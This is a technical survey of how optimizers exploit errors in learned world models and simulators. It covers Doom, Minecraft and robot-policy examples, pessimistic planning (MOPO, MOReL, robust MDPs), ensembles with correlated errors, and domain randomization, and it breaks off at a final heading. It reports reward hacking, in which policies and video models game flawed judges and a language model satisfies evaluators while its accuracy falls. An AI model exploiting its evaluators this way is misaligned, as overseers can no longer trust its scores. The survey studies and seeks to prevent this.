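The controller's inputs made the trick easier to find. The prediction network keeps a running memory, called its hidden state, which held 1,024 numbers in this experiment. The controller received all of them, along with 64 numbers describing the current frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The hidden state determines what the model predicts next, including any fireball, and every move changes it. The search could therefore tune the controller to push the hidden state toward values that produced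 no fireballs. Access to the hidden state also had a legitimate use, since it carries information about what is likely to happen next. In a car racing task, where the controller trained in the real environment, adding the hidden state raised the average score from 632 to 906.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random to make it harder to exploit. For each of the 64 numbers, the network outputs a blend of five bell curves, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled values vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

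| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the model sampled only its most likely predictions, and monsters never fired in those. No fireballs appeared whatever the player did, so training did not reward the controller for dodging. At higher temperatures, a trick that relied on an exact sequence of predictions no longer worked reliably. At 1.30, the model was so hard to survive in that the controller learned less.

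The scores in the model would have been a poor guide to the right temperature, since the highest one went with the lowest real score. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game. The results also vary a lot from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at that setting. The extra randomness made the model less realistic, because real fireballs move more predictably, but it led to a better policy because the model was harder to exploit.

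### Training agents inside large models

World models have since become much larger. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its world model has two billion parameters, over 300 times as many as the one for Doom. The agent practiced only inside the model. Its hardest goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

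In 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. It made an iron pickaxe, a necessary earlier step, in 29 percent of games. An agent built on a general vision-language model and trained to imitate the human players made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Dreamer 4's network also did better after practicing inside the world model than when it only imitated the players, so the optimizer learned things that carried over to the real game. These success rates don't measure how much better the agent did in the model than in the game.

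Hafner and colleagues took two precautions that may have helped. Half of their training data consisted of sequences in which a player completes a task, and they left these out when training the model to make predictions, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A model trained mostly on successes may predict success too often. They also penalized the policy for departing from human behavior.

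The Minecraft model still has visible errors. A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, but items in the inventory sometimes changed over time, and its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. Only 5 of the tasks worked in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building inside Oasis could have learned to place a few blocks and let the model generate the rest.

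Robot developers train policies in learned models for the same reasons. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model predicting a successful grasp for actions that failed when the robot carried them out. The paper explains that such errors compound because the model predicts from frames it has already generated, and that the policy moves away from the training data as it learns.

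The *WoVR* experiments used LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a hand-written simulator, as a stand-in for reality. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration of each task, succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. An earlier method, WMPO, trained the policy inside a fixed video model and raised its success rate to 50.9 percent, but the rate on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8 percent. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues used a different video model, started its predictions near critical moments, and retrained it once on the new policy's behavior. They reached 69.5 percent overall and 35.8 percent on the longest tasks. WMPO's lack of progress on long tasks fits the theory of compounding errors, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

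*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the video model fixed and reduced the reward for predictions that another network rated as unreliable. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for a version of WoVR without retraining. On a physical robot, it succeeded 32 times out of 40, compared with 27 out of 40 for the starting policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

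### Learned simulators as judges of robot policies

Developers also use learned simulators to compare finished policies, and overall, the simulated scores correlate strongly with real-world scores. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' simulated scores and their scores on a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 for policies with widely varying success rates.

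Predictions about single attempts are much less reliable. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several simulators correctly predicted success or failure for 74 percent of attempts. A vision-language model judged the generated videos, so some of the errors may have come from that model rather than the simulator.

A simulator can be this unreliable on single attempts and still rank policies well. Suppose it gets 26 percent of successes and 26 percent of failures wrong. A policy that really succeeds with probability p then has a predicted success rate of

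0.74p + 0.26(1 − p) = 0.26 + 0.48p.

This relationship is linear, so with enough trials the correlation is perfect. Yet the simulator assigns a 26 percent success rate to a policy that always fails. A high correlation is therefore little help to someone who needs to certify a minimum success rate.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how a baseline world model's predicted success rates related to actual success rates on three tasks for two-armed robots. The predicted rate was about 0.087 + 0.919p, where p is the actual rate. The model therefore overrated a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time by about 8 points, but one that succeeds 90 percent of the time by only about 1. It overrated weak policies because it often showed failed grasps ending in success. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

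*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found that policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than in reality, and that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. It suggests that developers could use the simulator to select good policies without real experiments. This is reasonable for policies that learned by imitation, like the ones it tested, but the correlations are much weaker evidence about policies optimized against the simulator.

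### Failures that look like successes

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot world models can tell good actions from bad ones. They took recordings of successful attempts and changed the actions partway through, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too soon. Running the altered versions in LIBERO produced 484 failures and 1,196 successes on one group of tasks.

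A publicly released model gave scores above 0.5, where a higher score means that success is more likely, to 79 percent of the failures but only about 70 percent of the successes. Overall, it distinguished the two no better than chance, so its scores would not have steered an optimizer toward a firm grip over a weak one.

The usual training data help explain this. If the recordings show only one action in each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what any other action would do. Ordinary tests can also miss the problem. The released system's robot policy succeeded in 98 percent of its attempts at these tasks, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 98 percent accuracy on those attempts.

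The same thing happened on a physical robot arm. After another model was trained further on successful demonstrations alone, its predictions for 27 of 30 failed attempts looked more like success than failure.

A world model that rarely mistakes failure for success can still be a poor verifier, because it may also fail to recognize success. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the released model scored only 2.5 percent of failures above 0.5, but it also scored almost no successes above 0.5.

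### A small gap between predicted and real return

A more direct test for exploitation is to let an optimizer choose the actions and then compare the model's predicted return with the return the agent earned. Spieler and Behnke did this on Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent swings a two-part pendulum upright using a single motor. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, they found only small differences between the two returns. They conclude that the policy may not have exploited the model, probably because the model predicted only a short way ahead and the agent planned again after every step. Replanning lets an agent respond to what actually happened before it takes many actions based on a wrong prediction.

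This result counts against the view that optimizers always exploit learned models, especially since the pendulum's chaotic motion is hard to predict. But the test was narrow. The agent controlled one motor, and its planner searched only weakly, improving five candidate plans with one gradient step each. The agent also kept collecting real experience during training, so the model had data from the states the agent's policy visited. Agents of this type averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on the task, so the experiment did not test a policy that a strong optimizer had pushed to a very high score.

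Spieler and Behnke found larger errors on Dog Run, where an agent moves a simulated dog using 38 control inputs. They examined the agent's value estimates, its learned forecasts of future return. In TD-MPC2, a common planning system, these estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. In a related system, episodes with lower real returns tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.74 depending on the planner. Planners exploiting the errors could produce this pattern, but so could some episodes being harder both to predict and to perform well in.

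Another test used value estimates from an agent trained without planning to judge a much stronger policy. The estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode. An optimizer can't exploit an underestimate to get a falsely high score, but the underestimate may cause it to overlook good actions.

### Designs and videos optimized against a scorer

The same problem can arise when an optimizer searches over designs instead of actions. Suppose a laboratory uses a learned model to predict the strength of new materials and makes only those with the highest scores. The search will favor materials that the model overrates, as Punch's search for carbon structures did, and the laboratory will discover the error only when it tests them.

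*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) examines video models trained to get high scores from automatic judges. Some videos hid physical defects with blur or shadow. Others showed almost no movement, simplified the background, or matched the written instructions while breaking the laws of physics. This is reward hacking, because the error is in the judge's score for the finished video. But if developers then use the video model as a simulator, those videos become its predictions, and a robot policy trained inside it can exploit the errors that the judge missed.

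## Pessimism: scoring actions by what the model is sure of

An ordinary planner scores each option by the model's best prediction, so it can choose an option just because the model overrates it. A pessimistic planner scores each option by a low estimate instead, and lowers it further where the model is less certain. Suppose the care home staff have timed the main corridor often enough to trust the model's prediction of 19 minutes to within 1 minute, but its prediction of 18 minutes for the back corridor could be off by 4. An ordinary planner compares 19 minutes with 18 and sends the robot down the back corridor, through the fire door. A pessimistic planner adds the possible error to each time, compares 20 minutes with 22, and sends the robot down the main corridor.

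### Why the bound survives the search

Let J(π) be a policy's true return, and let L(π) be a score that never exceeds J(π) for any policy the planner can choose. The pessimistic planner picks π̂, the policy with the highest L. Since L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy, it also holds for this one:

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂).

The robot does at least as well as its score, however many policies the planner compared, because none of them is overrated. The optimizer's curse occurs only when some options are overrated.

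The planner may still miss a better policy, but there is a limit to how much it can lose. Write J'(π) for the model's forecast, suppose the forecast is off by at most b(π), and set L(π) = J'(π) − b(π). For the truly best policy π*, the forecast is at least J(π*) − b(π*), so the score is at least J(π*) − 2b(π*). The chosen policy has the highest score, so

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2b(π*).

The regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at most 2b(π*), so the bound depends only on how uncertain the model is about one good policy. For an ordinary planner, the same steps give a bound of b(π*) + b(π̂), and b(π̂) can be very large because the search favors policies with large errors. A pessimistic planner can therefore use a model that is badly wrong about most policies, as long as b is large for those policies.

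The bound has to hold for all policies at once. If it holds for each policy with 95 percent probability, it will fail for about 50 policies in 1,000, and the search is likely to pick one of those.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Most work on pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) turns the bound on a whole policy's return into a penalty on the reward at each step.

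Their proof starts by comparing the model with the world one step at a time. Imagine that the robot's first k steps follow the model T' and the rest follow the world T. With k = 0 the return is the true one, and as k grows it approaches the model's forecast. Raising k by one changes a single transition. Adding up all these changes gives

J_T'(π) − J_T(π) = γ E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

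where the average is over the path that the policy takes in the model. G(s, a) is the average value of the next state under T' minus its average value under T, and the value of a state is the true return from there on.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1 / (1 − γ). Let u(s, a) be an upper bound on the total variation distance between T and T' at that state and action. Then G is at most u(s, a) / (1 − γ), and a planner gets a valid lower bound by replacing each reward with

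r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, λ is 9. If the model may misplace 1 percent of the probability for an action, the penalty is 0.09. If the model could be entirely wrong about an action, the penalty is 9, almost as much as the highest possible return of 10.

If u equaled δ everywhere, the penalties would add up to γδ / (1 − γ)², the original bound from the simulation lemma. The new bound improves on this because u can be smaller for familiar state-action pairs, and only pairs on the policy's simulated path add to the penalty. The same u also works for every policy. With 100 states and two actions in each, u must be correct for 200 pairs, and the bound then holds for all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

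However, the program Yu and colleagues tested has no such u. It instead uses the largest standard deviation that any of several neural networks predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and treat λ as a setting the user chooses.

On 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots that run or hop, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for a similar method without the penalty. A random policy scores 0 on this scale and an expert scores 100. But on one set that included expert hopping, MOPO scored 23.7, while the method without the penalty scored 56.0 and plain imitation scored 111.9.

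A pessimistic agent can still do better than the data it learned from. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after learning only from recordings of running straight ahead. MOPO's return was about 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312 on this task.

### Sending uncertain actions to a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. The method alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives the worst possible reward at every step. No real outcome can be worse than HALT, so the altered model can overestimate the true return only because of the small errors at known pairs and any error about where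 the agent starts.

The reward lost by avoiding unknown state-action pairs depends on how soon the best policy would reach one. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the best policy reaches an unknown pair after τ steps, the loss is at most 2γ^τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 73 for τ = 100 and 1.3 for τ = 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using the same recordings can do much better.

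In their working version, a pair is unknown when the predictions of four networks differ by more than a threshold. They compared MOReL with a planner that had no safeguard. That planner's true return often fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, while MOReL's kept rising almost steadily. MOReL's return in the altered model never substantially exceeded its true return. This is fairly direct evidence that pessimism can prevent exploitation, at least for the simulated robots and the amount of search in the experiment. MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 datasets.

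Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states, whereas a policy that enters HALT cannot leave it.

Some planners stop a simulated run when it reaches a place where the model is uncertain. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to entering a HALT state with a reward of zero. Zero is a bad outcome only if rewards are normally positive. The care home robot gets −1 for every minute of travel, so ending its run early would raise its score, and the planner would head for the places where the model's predictions are least accurate.

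### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set U of possible ones. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [min over T' in U of J_T'(π)].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most. If U contains the true model, the worst-case return cannot exceed the true return, so the proof above applies to every policy.

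Suppose we know only that the robot's chance of success in the grid square where it may fail to move east is between 0.3 and 0.6. If each attempt takes a minute, leaving the square takes between 1.7 and 3.3 minutes on average. A robust planner would prefer a detour that always takes 3 minutes.

The calculation works backward from later states to earlier ones, much like ordinary planning:

V(s) = max over a of min over T' in U of [r(s, a) + γ Σ T'(s' | s, a) V(s')].

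This step-by-step method works only if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a property called rectangularity. This requirement can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose the robot takes 2 minutes to go up a ramp and 4 to go down the other side with a light load, but 4 minutes up and 2 down with a heavy one. The trip takes 6 minutes with either load. A rectangular set also allows a heavy load on the way up and a light one on the way down, so the worst-case estimate is 8 minutes.

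Suilen and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm, two widely used verification tools, implement such methods. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer sound overapproximations, which support proofs in the same way.

The hard part is choosing U. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) uses the models consistent with the recordings. It proves that, with enough data, the resulting policy competes with any policy the recordings cover, so the concentrability coefficient C has to be small only for one good policy, not for every policy in the search. But the proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Earlier robust methods assumed approximate knowledge of every transition probability. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) objects that an agent could get this knowledge only by observing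 the failures it is supposed to avoid.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Pessimistic methods have improved a lot on the benchmark. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares methods on a newer version of the 12 datasets, where MOPO averages 70.3 and the best pessimistic method, VIPO, averages 83.6. The paper's own method, NEUBAY, averages 80.1 without any penalty. It trains a policy to do well on average across 100 learned models and to adapt as it runs. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a simulated run, stopping when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings.

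Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score, and the largest penalty cut it to 57.4. On one hopping dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right amount of pessimism varies by task, and researchers usually find it by testing policies in the true environment, as they did for NEUBAY. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an engineer could choose the penalty from recordings alone.

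Pessimism also works on physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes RWM-U, which trains robot policies from recorded data using a penalty like MOPO's. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and beat a conventional controller. Its planner cut off simulated runs where uncertainty was high, and the team kept updating the model with new data. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner meant to improve an existing policy did worse than that policy when the researchers removed a similar cutoff.

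### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the planner in the thousand-plan example knows the standard deviation of each plan's error, which is 1 for 990 plans and 10 for the other ten, and subtracts k standard deviations from each score. The best of the 990 then scores about 3.24 − k. A badly predicted plan whose error is z standard deviations scores 10z − 10k, so it wins if

z > k + (3.24 − k) / 10.

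For k = 2, the threshold is 2.12. Each of the ten plans exceeds it with probability 0.017, so one of them is chosen about 16 percent of the time. For k = 3, this happens about 1 percent of the time.

| Penalty, in standard deviations | A badly predicted plan wins, 1,000 plans | A badly predicted plan wins, 1 million plans | At least one of 1,000 plans scores above its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
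| 0 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 16% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1% | over 99% | 74% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A penalty of k = 3 nearly always keeps badly predicted plans from winning among 1,000 plans, but almost never does so among a million. The last column matters for a certificate because even a well-predicted plan can score too high. With k = 3, the planner usually picks a well-predicted plan, but that plan's score still averages about 0.24 when its true value is zero.

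For the scores to be valid lower bounds, k must exceed the largest of all the errors, measured in standard deviations. With normal errors, a penalty of

k = √(2 ln(n / p))

is enough to cover n plans with probability at least 1 − p. For p = 0.05, this gives 4.5 for 1,000 plans and 5.8 for a million. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x², the corresponding formula is √(n / p), and the penalty must rise from about 140 to about 4,500. An engineer who sets a penalty for a modest search and then gives the optimizer more computing power may lose the guarantee without changing the model at all.

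### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

So far the uncertainty estimate has correctly identified the ten badly predicted plans. Suppose it is wrongly 1 for them too. The planner then subtracts the same amount from all 1,000 scores, so their order doesn't change. A badly predicted plan wins 99 percent of the time, as it did with no penalty. With k = 3, its score averages about 12.4, but its true value is zero.

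A single wrong uncertainty estimate can make pessimism fail. If the estimated standard deviation is right for nine of the ten plans but is 1 for the last, the optimizer picks that last plan about 37 percent of the time at k = 3. The correlation between the estimated and true standard deviations across the 1,000 plans is still 0.95. An uncertainty estimate that is good on average can therefore fail in the same way as a world model that is good on average.

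The reason is that a pessimistic score has three parts:

score = true value + model error − penalty.

The optimizer can raise the score by finding a better plan, or by finding one whose value the model overestimates by more than the penalty. Pessimism removes the gain from errors that the uncertainty estimate detects, so the search moves toward plans for which that estimate is wrong.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether uncertainty estimates still track a model's error when policies exploit the model. They trained policies in learned models without a penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They then replayed each simulated step in the true simulator to measure the error. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between the spread of the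 networks' predictions and the actual error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on recordings of other policies. For a hopping robot, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests. Two other published measures of uncertainty had almost no correlation with the error on HalfCheetah.

An uncertainty estimate can also rank errors correctly and still be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released version of RWM-U on recordings of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between the estimate and the actual error was 0.90. If the estimate were the right size and the errors were normally distributed, 68 percent of them would fall within one estimated standard deviation, but only 16 percent did at the first step and 4.6 percent over 100 steps. One cause is that the five networks share most of their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

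Singh found that the estimate would have to be 6.6 times as large to match the errors at one step and 31 times as large over 100 steps, so no single λ corrects both. MOPO's proof depends only on the one-step errors, and a larger λ could correct the 6.6-fold shortfall if it were the same everywhere. But even after Singh rescaled the estimate separately for each horizon, large errors, which are the ones a search selects, were still too common. Over 100 steps, 84 percent of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of 95 percent.

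Neither study tested policies that an optimizer had trained against the penalized score. Singh trained no policies, and Lu and colleagues trained theirs without a penalty, so the correlations they report may be higher than those a pessimistic planner would encounter. MOReL's results are more encouraging, since its planner optimized a pessimistic score without substantially overrating its policies. Frauenknecht and colleagues regard this kind of uncertainty as a good indicator of model error only if the model has enough capacity to represent the world. For example, if every network leaves out the fire door, they can all predict the same wrong travel time.

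### Lost options and unprecedented events

Pessimism also rejects good options that are unfamiliar. The NEUBAY paper gives the example of two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A planner with a large enough penalty always plays that one, even if the other pays out nine times in ten.

Cohen and Hutter use this reluctance. Their idealized agent assigns a probability to each world in a very large class of possible worlds. At every step it takes the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to β, say 95 percent, and chooses the policy whose worst outcome across them is best. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person, and is more likely to do so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help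 falls toward zero.

They also prove a safety result for events that have never happened and that can be described within a chosen limit on complexity. With β high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody thought to list it as a danger. For a world in which the event would be harmless, the class can include a twin that is identical until the event occurs and gives no reward afterward. Earlier observations cannot distinguish the two, so the twin keeps its share of the agent's belief. If β is high enough for the worst case to include the twin, the agent has a reason to avoid the event.

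The proof assumes that the true world is in the class, and the agent's calculations generally take too long to be practical. The agent also avoids causing good events that have never happened before, such as the first use of a safer route, unless the mentor causes them first.

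## Using many models: ensembles and domain randomization

A plan that depends on one model's mistake will probably fail in a model that makes different mistakes. A planner can score each plan in several models and prefer plans that do well in most or all of them. In the care home, a second map would show how slow the fire door is if its maker had walked the back corridor, but not if they had copied the first map.

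Researchers usually get the extra models either by training several networks on recorded data or by running a hand-written simulator many times with different settings.

### Ensembles of learned models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential version called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random sample of the recorded steps. Each sample is drawn with replacement and is as large as the original dataset, so it contains about 63 percent of the original steps, some of them several times. The networks see similar evidence and make similar predictions where data is plentiful, but their predictions diverge where it is scarce.

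The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of disagreement among M networks:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ |fₘ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)|²,

where fₘ is one network's prediction and f̄ is the average prediction. If five networks predict that a robot will move 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimeters, u is 0.4. If they predict 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18, the average is still 10, but u is 35.6.

Many pessimistic planners subtract a penalty based on this number, but PETS does not. To score a sequence of actions, it simulates many copies of the robot, uses randomly assigned networks to predict how each copy moves, and averages the rewards. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times less data than one leading method that learns without a model and 125 times less than another.

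Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, used an ensemble to stop the policy from exploiting model errors. When they trained a simulated swimmer in a single learned model, its predicted return rose while its real return fell. Their method, ME-TRPO, trains several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. At every simulated step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so an exploit has to keep working as the networks change. Training continues only while the policy improves in more than 70 percent of the networks.

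Kurutach and colleagues got better results as they increased the ensemble from one network to 5, 10 and 20. But when they used the networks' average or median prediction at each step, instead of the prediction of one network chosen at random, the policy's real performance on HalfCheetah fell late in training. An average of five predictions is itself a single model, and an optimizer can exploit its errors too. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found little benefit for planning from using more than five networks.

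### Averages, lowest scores and shared errors

In the thousand-plan example, how much an ensemble helps depends heavily on whether its models make the same mistakes. With a single model, the optimizer picks one of the ten badly predicted plans 99 percent of the time, and the chosen plan's predicted score averages 15.4, although every plan is worth zero.

Now suppose five equally accurate models score every plan. The planner can use each plan's average score or, as a simple form of pessimism, its lowest score. Each cell of the table shows how often a badly predicted plan wins, followed by the average winning score.

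| Score used | All errors independent | All errors correlated at 0.8 | Errors on the ten plans identical in every model, others independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 99%, 6.9 | 99%, 14.1 | 99.7%, 15.4 |
| Lowest of five | 21%, 1.2 | 90%, 9.5 | 99.8%, 15.4 |

Averaging five models with independent errors divides the typical error for every plan by √5. This makes the selected plan's score less inflated, but the ten badly predicted plans still have errors ten times as large as the rest, so the optimizer selects one of them as often as before.

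Using the lowest score works much better because a worthless plan scores above zero only if all five models overrate it, which happens once in 32 times. Each additional model halves that chance. With 20 independent models, the chance that they all overrate at least one of 1,000 plans is only about 0.1 percent, and 30 models give the same chance for a million plans. With only five models, a search over a million plans almost always picks a badly predicted one, with an average score of about 11.

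These benefits mostly disappear when the models share errors. In the last column, taking the lowest score makes a badly predicted plan slightly more likely to win than with one model, because it lowers the scores of the well-predicted plans, on which the models differ a little, and leaves the scores of the ten badly predicted plans unchanged. Even if the models make identical errors on only one of those ten, that plan wins about 45 percent of the time.

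Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what correlation does to an average. If each model's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of the average score has variance

σ² [1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ].

The M models are therefore equivalent to M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of ρ = 0.8, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise this above 1.25.

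Disagreement between models doesn't reveal the error they share. Each model's error is a sum c + uₘ, where c is the same in every model and uₘ is specific to model m. The average score keeps all of c, but c cancels out of the differences between models, so their disagreement depends only on the uₘ. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can recover c either. If every model gives a plan a score of 15, the plan may be worth 15, or it may be worth zero, with every model wrong by 15. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence.

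### Measurements of shared error

Models that share data, architecture or assumptions are more likely to make the same mistakes. Singh found that 89 percent of the weights are identical across the five networks in the released version of RWM-U. The program also feeds the average prediction back to all five at every step, so their predictions cannot drift apart over time. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one estimated standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Training the networks separately also helped, roughly halving the ratio of error to disagreement. Neither change brought the share close to the expected 68 percent.

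Disagreement can also stop tracking error when a policy does something unusual. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five world models of a running robot, trained separately on top of the same image-processing network. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the robot followed an ordinary policy for the task, but 0.03 when it acted at random. In two other families of models, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42 across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the failure isn't universal. But an optimizer looks for unusual actions, and disagreement in the first family gave almost no warning of errors on those.

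*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a more misleading pattern in the type of model used by earlier versions of the Dreamer agent. These models compress camera images into a short internal description and predict how it changes. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting toward familiar internal states, where the networks agree, even though the real robot was in a different state. The robot also tended to be doing well in familiar states, so the model predicted too much reward. A planner that penalized disagreement would have applied little extra penalty to those predictions.

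Models from different organizations also seem to make strongly correlated errors, though the best evidence comes from language models answering questions, a different task from predicting the effects of actions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of small models on estimation problems, or 0.6 to 0.7 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases.

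Voting doesn't remove errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors. An optimizer may therefore have fewer errors to exploit in better models, but more that work in every model.

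Optimizers exploit errors that every member of an ensemble shares. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy several evaluators at once. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on math problems fell. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce this exploitation but don't eliminate it. The ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when only the final stage differed.

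### Random friction, mass and lighting

Domain randomization applies the same idea to a hand-written simulator. Before each simulated run, the program draws properties such as friction, mass, motor delay or the color of the floor from ranges that an engineer has chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return over these draws:

max over π of E[J_ξ(π)],

where ξ stands for one set of drawn values and J_ξ(π) is the policy's return in the simulator with those values. A trick that works only at one exact friction pays off in few runs, so training rarely rewards it. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player benefited in a similar way from a more random model.

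In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise. On the real robot, the controllers behaved most like they had in simulation when the simulated noise was realistic. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated scenes with randomized appearances, including textures that looked nothing like real ones. The network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized the physics instead (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, 2017). They trained a robot arm only in simulation to push an object to a target, and it performed about as well on the real task as in simulation.

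Frauenknecht and colleagues describe training in a randomized simulator as the common approach to reinforcement learning in robotics, with successes in drone racing and walking robots. They also find choosing the randomization ranges tedious. Narrow ranges may leave out the real robot, while wide ones can make the policy too cautious. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off in racing, where more randomization made policies more robust but limited their performance.

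Successful transfer to a real robot is good evidence that a policy does not depend heavily on the simulator's errors. It is weaker evidence of how much randomization helped. Measuring that would require a comparison on the same robot with policies trained without randomization.

### Errors that randomization does not reach

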